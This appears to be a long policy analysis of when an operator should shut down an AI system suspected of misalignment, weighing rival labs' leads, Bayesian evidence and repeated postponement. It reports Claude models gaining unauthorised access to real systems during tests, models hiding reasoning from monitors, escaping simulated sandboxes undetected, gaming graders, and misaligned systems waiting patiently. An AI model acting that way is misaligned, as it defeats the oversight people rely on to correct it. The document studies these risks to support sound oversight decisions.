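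Anthropic has given two different accounts of similar incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint about a letter to Congress in which the company attributed the incidents to the faulty setup "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked the letter back.

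Part of the disagreement is about what "misalignment" means. An agent that breaks rules to finish its assigned task is behaving in a way nobody intended, but is probably less dangerous than one with long-term plans of its own. An operator who counts such over-persistence as misalignment should therefore use a high p and a fairly low h. One who reserves the word for hidden aims should use a lower p and a higher h, and add the harm an over-persistent agent could do separately. Combining the low p with the low h would be a mistake, because it leaves over-persistence out of p but still uses it to lower h.

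### How much a clean test is worth

If an operator sees a warning sign and runs another test, a clean result is reassuring only if a misaligned system would probably have failed that test.

Of the 1,050 imaginary systems that showed the first sign, 60 are misaligned. Suppose a second, independent test catches 60% of misaligned systems and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Then 24 misaligned systems and 891 sound ones pass, and p falls from 5.7% to 2.6%. This is below the break-even value, so the operator can keep its system running if it passes. But if the test catches only 20% of misaligned systems, 48 of them pass and p falls only to 5.1%. This is still above the break-even value, so the operator should shut the system down even if it passes.

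With newer models, tests seem to be moving towards the less useful end of that range. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studies monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than it had expected.

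One such property is that models write out their reasoning when they work on hard problems, so a monitor can read it. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the institute's figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested could solve only those that would take such a student about six minutes.

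*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a separate estimate of roughly 15 to 40 minutes across a wider set of tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that models would pass seven minutes by 2028.

AISI also told models to leave particular things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. In another experiment, AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 actually made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with below 15% for earlier models.

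These results do not show that the models would try to escape unprompted, because the institute gave them explicit instructions. It has no figures on how often they hide things in ordinary use. It tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards turned off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions. As 凤凰网 reported, AISI still considers monitoring useful.

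The findings are therefore better evidence about t, the chance that a test would catch a misaligned system, than about p, and they suggest that t is falling for at least some tests. An operator should not assume that a test that worked on last year's model works equally well on this year's. The operator should first check whether the test can catch a deliberately misaligned version of the new model, though even this check may overestimate t if that version is worse at hiding than a model that became misaligned unintentionally.

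OpenAI has seen a similar decline. The company once described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but in its own tests, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that monitoring written reasoning "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported.

OpenAI also counts how often a model writes about how its testers will grade it and then acts on this in a way that undermines the test. If the count falls, the model may be undermining tests this way less often, or it may only be writing about grading less often.

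However, misbehaving models still leave a lot of evidence. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, points out that traces in logs and written reasoning made the recent incidents much easier to notice. So for now, a clean record is some evidence that a system has not misbehaved. Rein advises treating everything a possibly hostile system writes as untrusted, and protecting the software that records it as carefully as any other critical security system.

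### Who makes the estimate

The first estimate usually comes from the company that built the system, which has the best information and a large stake in the answer. Outside reviewers have less to gain from a low number, but they depend on the company for access. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say none of their conclusions changed during Anthropic's checks.

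In November, however, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Fear of competitors can make a system harder for the public to check, as well as harder to switch off. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take more of them on trust.

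In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives them. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss its October review, which was quite critical of a company that could have blocked it.

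A more unusual problem is that the suspect system may do some of the analysis. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, even though Claude is the model family being assessed. Constantin reported that the review took 24 minutes and that Claude noted its own conflict of interest. We would hope for that disclosure from an honest model, but a misaligned one could easily write it too.

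Companies do this partly because there is too much material for people to read. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work for similar cases. A simple first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person working full-time and reading one transcript a minute would need about 77 years to review them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This shows that the search worked to some extent, but Claude might still not have reported an incident that it had a reason to hide.

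A model can also miss its own faults without hiding anything. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, which are models trained to describe what is going on inside another model. The team gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation it had inherited but caught the other one. The team found the same pattern in 20 models with secret words. The fixations were harmless and artificial, so the experiment is only a rough guide to serious misalignment, but it is a good reason not to build an auditing model from the model under suspicion.

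Under Bayes' theorem, a clean report from the suspect provides no evidence that it is sound if a misaligned system would be just as likely to write one. A report that counts against the suspect is more informative, because a system trying to stay in use would rarely volunteer it. An operator can therefore let the suspect search for problems, provided that people or an unrelated model check its findings and a random sample of what it passes over. The operator should not lower p just because the suspect found nothing.

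## Estimating how much worse the outside threat becomes after a shutdown

The break-even rule also needs d, which measures only the protection that a sound system adds, not the total outside threat. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes one such threat. GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run, built attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had been published but not yet sent to users. Criminals can try this whether or not an American company switches off its best system.

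### From a lead to a probability

An operator worried about a rival can estimate d in steps. It needs to know how long its lead is, how much of the lead a shutdown would use up, what the rival could do once it caught up, whether the suspect system would have prevented that, and what older systems could still prevent.

Suppose the operator is six months ahead, and a shutdown would raise the chance that the rival catches up within the year by 50 percentage points. A rival that caught up would have a 10% chance of causing the feared harm. In half of those cases it would have caused the harm even from behind, so keeping the suspect system running would prevent only the other half. Older systems could prevent a fifth of what is left. Then

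d = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.02

which is the figure in the base example. If older systems could prevent half of what is left instead of a fifth, d would fall to 0.0125 and the break-even probability from 4.8% to 3.0%.

The chain of fractions covers only harm from losing the lead. Multiplying several fractions together nearly always gives a small number, so any harm the chain leaves out matters. A system that guards networks also protects people directly, and a shutdown removes that protection even if no rival ever catches up. The operator should estimate that loss separately and add it.

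### How long the lead is

Most recent estimates of the lead count the time between the trailing group's best model and the leading group's first model with a similar score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. Government estimates include *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

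| Estimate | Trailing model | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | General | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (American) | General | 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
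| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese) | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese) | General | 8 months |

Two other estimates fall in the same range. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general index in early 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. People in the industry disagree more widely. 凤凰网 reported two opinions from the week in July that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. An unnamed Anthropic executive thought Claude was six to 12 months ahead of its Chinese competitors. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist, said open models might now be only two or three months behind.

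Some of the spread comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to 10 on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and some public tests have become too easy to separate the models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored within two points of every American model CAISI listed on one set of competition mathematics problems. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 80% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

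Other estimates rest on very little testing. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported a score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. But CAISI had only one benchmark for Kimi K3, with 41 tasks, all about turning software flaws into attacks.

All these comparisons use released models, which is a bigger problem for an operator because the suspect system may be unreleased, and so may the rival's best one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, observes that Chinese companies seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private. A company can also weaken a model before releasing it. According to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot deliberately limited its October model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a test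 of that model could understate what Moonshot can build. American companies hold models back too, so the true lead could be longer or shorter than the public one.

Release dates also affect the figures. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no stronger open model came out in those 29 days.

Finally, these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the rival is now, whereas d depends on how long the rival will need to get to where the leader is now. The two are equal only if the rival moves as fast as the leader did. It may well be slower, because it has fewer chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. But the rival may also be faster, because it is easier to follow than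 to lead, especially for a company that can copy the leader.

### How much of the lead a shutdown uses up

Suppose an operator has a six-month lead over a rival, normally progresses at the same speed, and needs four months to build a replacement it trusts. If all research stops during those four months, the lead shrinks to two months. If older models keep research going at half speed, it shrinks to four.

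A complete stop would put the rival a month ahead if the operator's lead is three months, but would leave the operator four months ahead if the lead is eight months. Disagreements about the lead therefore matter most when the shutdown would last about as long as the lead. For a two-week shutdown, it makes little difference which estimate in the table is right.

Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the American lead was "at least several months" and wants policies that would extend it to 12 to 24 months. A lead that long would still be large after a four-month shutdown. Anthropic also argues that companies feel pressure to skip safety measures when the race is close. If the lead is valuable because it leaves time for safety, replacing a suspect system seems like a good use of that time.

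A shutdown may also slow the rival down. Anthropic attributes much of China's closeness in AI to smuggled or rented American chips and to distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, and that the weak cyber results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model fit the accusation. If a rival depends on copying a publicly available system, it loses its source when that system is shut down. A shutdown would not slow the rival this way if the suspect system was only ever used in-house, because the rival could not query it.

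A company's lead is also easy to confuse with its country's lead. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 on Epoch AI's general index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic could have shut down Opus 5.5 without lowering the best American score. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174, and shutting it down would have returned the best American score to 169. An official who defends a suspect system as vital to staying ahead of China should therefore be able to explain why other American companies' systems would not be enough.

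Shutting down one company's system could seriously weaken national security if the government has built its defences around that system, or if it is an unreleased system far ahead of everything else, like OpenBrain's Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. The other American systems might also have the same fault and have to stop too. Without a reason like these, the national-security value of one company's system is much smaller than the value of the whole country's lead.

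By the same scores, a company afraid of a domestic competitor has almost no lead to protect. A shutdown would certainly put the company behind. But the competitor can already do nearly everything the company fears, so the added danger has to come from the competitor gaining customers, money and influence.

### What the rival could do, and what could still stop it

A rival that catches up causes harm only if someone uses the ability it has gained. Anthropic argues that this could happen quickly, because an authoritarian government could deploy a new military capability in "weeks, not years". China's military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic adds that if a Chinese company had built something like Mythos Preview first, the Communist Party would have had first use of a system that finds software flaws and links them into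 attacks.

But the Mythos example is about a rival that gets ahead, and a shutdown might only let the rival catch up. A country that has only caught up is in a bad position to start a war, because its opponent has similar AI, more computing power and nuclear weapons. Anthropic says that "race" is a misleading word because there is no finish line. If so, the operator could later make up for a few lost months, and the chance of disaster in the meantime might be quite small.

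The main argument on the other side is that a lead may compound. Anthropic expects AI to do a growing share of the work of building its successors, so whoever has the better system should improve faster. An operator could then permanently lose its lead through a short shutdown at the wrong moment, and the figure for the third step in the chain, 10% in the example, could be several times larger. Nobody has good data on this, and an operator who relies on compounding should at least be able to show that the suspect system is speeding up the operator's research now.

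The next step is to estimate whether the suspect system would have prevented the harm. Some evidence suggests that a strong model can protect people. With Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The protection is incomplete because each published fix also gives attackers a clue until users receive the update, as the GLM 5.3 experiment showed. Still, a company doing this kind of work at scale would give up real protection by stopping.

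How much it gives up depends on what it falls back on. Mantell and Stewart give scores on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index that allow a rough check:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the best in October 2026 | 171 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 165 |
| GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October 2026 | 160 |

A defender that withdrew October's best model and went back to April's would still have had a better model than any criminal could download. That suggests a fairly small d for criminal attacks. However, an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some scores come from only a few tests. A hostile state is a harder case because it may have a private model better than anything on the list.

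### Rule by an adversary and loss of control

The decision also depends on how bad the external harm (E) would be compared with a catastrophe caused by the suspect system (M). In the argument about China, the comparison is often between rule by an adversary whose AI obeys it and loss of control to an AI that obeys nobody.

Anthropic takes the risk of AI-enabled dictatorship very seriously because dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders. Secret police get tired, soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot, and surveillance takes a lot of staff. AI could remove that limit. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likewise worries about a fully automated drone army that would follow unlawful orders when trained humans might object. He also takes loss of control seriously, writing that autonomous misbehaviour by AI could, in extreme cases, threaten humanity.

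Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think loss of control would be far worse than being conquered. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whichever country made it. On that view, conquest would be terrible, but people living under a dictatorship are still alive, their rulers are human, and dictatorships have ended before.

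The appeal to history is the weak point in this argument. Past dictatorships ended partly because their enforcers changed sides, and obedient machines might never do so. If AI could make a dictatorship permanent and worldwide, the gap between E and M would be much smaller. Some people would say that endless oppression is worse than extinction. Setting E at twice M in the base example raises the break-even probability to about 17%.

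We still think loss of control is the worse of the two outcomes in most versions, because human rulers usually want at least some people to live tolerable lives, while a misaligned AI might have no use for anyone. But this judgment depends on values as well as facts, and reasonable committee members' estimates of how the two compare could differ severalfold.

A more avoidable mistake is to take d from one outcome and E from another. In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, the Chinese state uses them for repression at home, its hackers get into more foreign infrastructure, and its cheap AI spreads through poorer countries. That would be a serious loss, but it falls short of world conquest and is much less serious than the destruction of civilisation.

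If a shutdown raises the chance of this outcome by 20 percentage points, and the outcome is a twentieth as bad as an AI catastrophe, then d·E is 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01, and p* is 4.8%, as in the base example. If somebody keeps the 20 points but sets E at 0.5 because they are imagining conquest, p* rises to 33%. Each number might be defensible separately, but the 20 points are for the milder outcome and the 0.5 is for conquest. An operator who fears several outcomes should estimate d and E for each one, multiply them, and add up the products.

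### If the rival's system is misaligned too

So far this section has assumed that the rival's AI does what the rival wants, which may be optimistic. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

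The DeepSeek result is weaker evidence of misalignment than it looks, because a model that helps anyone who asks is dangerous due to its obedience. Rivals use similar training methods, so evidence that one company's system is misaligned is a better reason to suspect the others. A rival that distilled its model from the suspect system might also have copied some of that system's faults.

This possibility weakens the fear of conquest. A government that cannot control its own AI cannot use it to run a lasting empire, and building a more powerful system before that government does is less urgent if the system would destroy whoever built it. But the possibility also strengthens a different argument for deferral, because a rival's misaligned AI could be as destructive as the operator's own. If the suspect system is in fact sound and would help contain the rival's AI, shutting it down could be a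 very serious mistake.

In the base example, p* depends heavily on which external AIs the suspect system protects against. Suppose the external harm comes from an obedient AI half the time, with a loss of 0.5, and from a misaligned one the other half, with a loss of 1. If keeping the suspect system running protects equally well against both, the average loss rises to 0.75 and p* rises from 4.8% to 7.0%. If it protects only against the obedient AI, d halves and p* falls to 2.4%.

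Which of these figures is more accurate depends on how the operator's system would reduce the threat. A good defensive system might block a misaligned AI's attempts to copy itself onto other computers. A lead in capability might also help with diplomacy: Anthropic argues that America has more influence over Chinese safety practices when it is well ahead. But a lead does not by itself make anyone else's training safer, and a rival that thinks it is falling behind may take more risks. If the operator cannot describe how its system would stop a rival's uncontrolled AI, it should use something nearer the lower figure.

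The operator's caution makes less difference the more likely it is that somebody else will destroy the world anyway. If a rival's AI has a 10% chance of causing the same catastrophe that year whatever the operator does, the operator's system matters only in the other 90% of cases. If the protection lost by shutting down stays the same, p* rises only to about 5.3%. Even a 50% chance of catastrophe from elsewhere would raise it to only 9.1%. The operator's own risk would become negligible only if catastrophe from elsewhere were nearly certain, and in that case the suspect system would probably not be providing much protection either.

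### How sensitive the decision is to d

Changing only d in the base example gives these thresholds:

| Cut in the probability of external harm (d) | p* |
|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 1.2% |
| 1 point | 2.4% |
| 2 points (base example) | 4.8% |
| 4 points | 9.1% |
| 8 points | 17% |

When d is small, doubling it roughly doubles the threshold. An operator could easily misestimate d by a factor of two, because published estimates of the lead alone range from about three to eight months, and the later steps are harder to measure.

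In the previous section's example, one warning sign raised the probability of misalignment to 5.7%. At that probability, the operator should shut the system down if d is 2 points and keep it running if d is 4 points. The decision changes at about 2.4 points, which is uncomfortably close to the base figure. A second independent warning sign would raise the probability to 27%, and d would then have to be about 15 points to justify keeping the system running.

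## How one postponement leads to the next

An operator who keeps a suspect system running for another month will face the same decision when that month ends, usually with the same rival close behind. A series of postponements can be a serious mistake even if each one looks sensible.

### The risk over a year

Suppose that running the system carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each month. The chance of getting through one month safely is 99%, so the chance of getting through 12 is 0.99^12, or about 88.6%. The risk is therefore about 11.4% over a year and 21.4% over two years. Over 69 months, a catastrophe is more likely than not.

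Deferral can still be justified despite these totals. If a month of the system's protection really outweighs a 1% chance of catastrophe, a year of protection outweighs a year of that risk. Repeated deferral becomes a mistake when the monthly comparison leaves something out, such as the fact that shutting the system down will be no easier next month.

Suppose an AI catastrophe is a loss of 100, and each month of running the system adds an expected loss of 1. A rival is close, and the operator thinks that shutting down now would lose 4.5 in protection. It expects the danger from the rival to ease soon, so that shutting down next month would lose only 3. The total expected loss from waiting a month is then about 4, which is less than the 4.5 from shutting down now.

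If the danger eases, the operator was right to wait. If the danger persists but the operator still expects it to ease soon, the comparison will favour waiting again the next month, and the month after that. An operator who finally shuts the system down after a year of this has taken on an expected loss of about 15, compared with 4.5 for shutting it down at the start.

A threat with a known end is therefore a much better reason to defer than one that persists. Suppose criminals are exploiting a software flaw, hospitals need three months to install the fix, and the suspect system is guarding their networks until then. Deferral means accepting about a 3% risk, after which the reason for it is gone. A rival that is two months behind, like DeepCent in *AI 2027*, is a threat with no such end date, because it may well still be two months behind next year. If its closeness justifies running the system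 in September, it justifies running it in every later month too. The operator has in effect decided to run the system indefinitely, and should weigh years of risk against a shutdown. Giving each deferral an expiry date makes the operator reconsider, but the decision will be the same if the threat hasn't changed.

The 11.4% figure also assumes that every month brings a new 1% risk. Suppose instead that the system is 5% likely to be misaligned, and that a misaligned system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe each month. The risk in the first month is still 1%, but the total risk is about 4.7% after a year and can never exceed 5%. If the system is 50% likely to be misaligned and a misaligned system has a 2% monthly chance, the total risk is 10.8% after one year and 19.2% after two. Long deferrals therefore add the most risk when misalignment is likely but slow to cause harm, or when the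 operator keeps creating new uncertainty about alignment by training new versions and giving them more access.

### Quinn's self-torturer

A well-known puzzle in philosophy is similar. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Warren Quinn (1990) imagines a man wearing a medical device that passes electric current through his body. The dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may try out all the settings, and then he must either keep his current setting or move up by one. He gets $10,000 for each step up and may never go back down.

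The man cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he has a good reason to take the money. But the high settings are agonising, and if he reached them he would gladly give up his whole fortune to return to 0. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls such preferences intransitive, meaning that the options cannot be ranked from best to worst. It also describes the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou's argument that a community can fall into the same trap with pollution, even if its members all want the same thing. By the same reasoning, a committee could defer a shutdown for too long even if no one on it is selfish or badly informed.

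The puzzle fits the AI case because the extra risk from one more month rarely seems large enough to justify a shutdown, while the lead that the delay preserves is easy to see. It also explains why self-imposed limits are hard to keep. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) points out that the reasons for choosing a particular number are often too vague to rule out a slightly different one. A committee that allows itself six months will have trouble explaining why seven would be wrong.

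But a 1% chance of catastrophe is small only as a probability. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, deferring shutdown for one month adds 80 million expected deaths. Quinn's man also knows what every setting feels like, whereas the operator does not know whether its system is misaligned. And his pain rises gradually, so he can stop when it starts to bother him.

That last difference undermines otherwise good advice. Budolfson (2024) argues in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* that the man's preferences need not be intransitive. Each extra $10,000 is worth less to him as he gets richer, so at some setting another step must stop being worthwhile, even if he can't tell exactly where. Budolfson advises continuing until you can tell that you have passed the best point, and then stopping.

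Budolfson compares this to a game in which someone secretly draws a number from 1 to 1,000. The player wins $10,000 a day until the day count reaches the number, and loses $100 a day from then on. The best plan is to keep playing until the first loss. But if the first losing day also wipes out everything the player has won, the best plan is to stop after 500 days, even if the player has won every day so far. An operator facing a sudden catastrophe is playing something like the second game, so it has to choose a stopping point before it has seen a reason to stop.

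Someone will always ask why the shutdown has to happen this month rather than next. The encyclopedia describes a reply by Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, who consider a person surfing the web instead of writing an important memo. One more second of surfing never makes the difference, but the person still has to stop in time, and may stop at a moment that is not special. Similarly, a committee does not have to prove that this month is decisive.

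### Akerlof's unsent parcel

The economist George Akerlof took more than eight months to send a box of clothes from India to the United States. His colleague Joseph Stiglitz had left it behind after a visit, and every morning Akerlof decided to send it the next day. In *Procrastination and Obedience* (Akerlof, 1991), he modelled such decisions, in which each delay causes a small loss but the losses can add up to a large one. He applied the idea to savings, drug abuse, politics and bureaucratic organisations.

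Akerlof's mistake resembles the one in the example of the 4.5 and the 3. The trouble of doing something today is vivid and the same trouble tomorrow seems smaller, but when tomorrow comes we make the same comparison again. A shutdown is easy to put off because it halts research and angers customers immediately, while most of its benefit is in preventing a disaster that people would otherwise see only later.

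The comparison has limits. Sending the box was never going to be easier the next day, whereas an operator can be right that this month is unusually dangerous. The stakes also differ greatly. *The Human Face of Economics* (Loungani, 2011) reports that Akerlof said that he does not procrastinate "on things that really matter" and that Stiglitz did not really need the box. That is only partly reassuring, since many people put off saving for retirement, which does matter to them.

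A committee can guard against repeated postponement by checking its own record of deferrals. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, found that when a task's burdens are immediate, a slight bias towards the present can do severe harm only to people who are naive about their own future self-control. A committee that has deferred six times because it expected the next month to be easier should put very little trust in that forecast the seventh time.

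### When waiting is rational

Waiting can be the right choice if it provides information. The standard argument comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates it with a piece of land that somebody can develop now, develop in a second period or leave wild. Development is permanent, and nobody will know the land's future value until the second period.

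Suppose the land will be worth 10 in the second period if it is wild. If it is developed, it will be worth either 0 or 18, with equal odds, which averages 9. An owner who had to commit now would keep it wild and get 10. An owner who can wait will choose 10 in the bad case and 18 in the good one, for an average of 14. The difference of 4 is the option value of waiting. In general,

option value = E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D])

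where W is the value of the land if wild, D is its value if developed, and E[ ] means the average over what might happen. The option value is never negative, because better information cannot make the best choice worse on average. It can still be too small to justify waiting. Here, the owner should develop at once if doing so would earn more than 5 in the first period.

An operator that keeps the system's weights can reverse a shutdown, but deferring the shutdown risks a catastrophe that nobody can reverse. In this important respect, deferral is more like developing wild land than leaving it wild, although people usually describe it as waiting for more evidence. Arrow and Fisher's argument for caution about irreversible development therefore seems to favour shutting the system down while investigators work, and restarting it if they clear it.

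The main objection is that a lost lead may be irreversible too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that the costs of a policy can be as permanent as the damage it prevents. Suppose the system is 5.7% likely to be misaligned, as in the earlier example after one warning sign, and a month's investigation would settle the question. With the base figures and the 100-point scale, the expected loss for that month is about 0.10 if the system keeps running and about 0.08 if it is paused. The investigation is well worth doing either way, because knowing the answer would reduce the expected loss over the rest of the year by about 0.86.

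Pausing the system causes a slightly smaller loss than investigating while it runs, provided that its protection returns when it restarts. If a one-month pause permanently ended the lead and removed the whole year's protection, the loss would be about 0.94, roughly ten times the loss from investigating while the system ran. An operator who wants to keep the system running during an investigation should therefore explain why a short pause would do lasting damage. It might if leads compound quickly, but a rival six months behind would not catch up in a month.

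Whether the operator learns anything also depends on what it does with the system. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption may not hold for evidence about an AI system. Some kinds of evidence come only from watching the system work, which favours keeping it running in some form. Other kinds require the operator to intervene. OpenBrain, for example, got its proof by questioning isolated copies of Agent-4, and another month of normal operation would probably have taught it very little.

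Fisher says the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. An operator that defers for this reason should be able to name the test, the date of the result, and what result would make it shut the system down. Even then, the option to shut down may not last. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* warns that delay can mean missing key windows of opportunity. A shutdown achieves much less once a system has copied itself elsewhere or a thief has its weights.

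Waiting can also give an operator time to prepare a safer replacement. If one will be ready in three months, the operator can wait and switch directly to it, without a gap in protection. At 1% a month, the wait adds a loss of about 3 on the same scale, which may be worth accepting. But if the replacement is still three months away after two months of work, waiting has brought the operator no closer to a safe switch. Waiting is even harder to justify if the suspect system is building its own successor, as Agent-4 does in the "race" ending.

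### What a quiet month shows

A month without incident can sometimes justify postponing the shutdown for another month. Suppose the probability that the system is misaligned, p, is 5%, a misaligned system has a 20% chance of revealing itself each month, and an aligned one never raises an alarm. After one month without incident, Bayes' theorem gives a new p of 0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95), or about 4%. This moves p from just above the base break-even value of 4.8% to below it.

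A misaligned system that is waiting for a good opportunity will behave well until it finds one. Quiet months then show almost nothing, because a sound system and a patient misaligned one look the same. The operator does not know which kind it might have, so a mixture is more realistic:

| If misaligned, the system would | p after 1 quiet month | After 6 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal itself with 20% probability each month | 4.0% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
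| Reveal itself with 1% probability each month | 5.0% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Wait for an opportunity | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Be equally likely to do the first or the third | 4.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

In the last row, a quiet year nearly halves the probability of misalignment but raises the share of it that comes from a patient system from half to about 94%. The operator should therefore expect any remaining misalignment to be better hidden and perhaps more dangerous. An operator who lowers p after a quiet year may also need to raise h, the chance that a misaligned system would cause a catastrophe.

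The 20% figure also depends on good monitoring, which the UK AI Security Institute has found is getting harder.

### Warnings that became normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets, which let hot gas escape. NASA had known about O-ring damage for years. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers had tried repeated fixes, including a heat-resistant putty. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk.

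Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that 34 people in three places discussed a forecast of 22°F (−5.5°C) by telephone the night before the launch. Engineers warned about the cold but lacked the data to persuade the managers. Geraghty writes in *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* that strong faith in the backup seals had turned a firm "no-go below 53°F" into a vague view that colder was worse.

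The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent ten years studying the decision to launch Challenger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that people at NASA had explained away one unwelcome result after another until damage to the O-rings seemed ordinary, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". She also found that secrecy between departments had kept knowledge scattered. She rejected the usual account, that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly overruled the engineers. If Vaughan is right, putting honest people in charge of a suspect AI system will not be enough to prevent the same drift.

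NASA based its confidence on 24 earlier flights. If each flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, 24 safe returns in a row would still have happened about 38% of the time. Twenty-four safe months with an AI system would be no stronger evidence against a 4% monthly risk.

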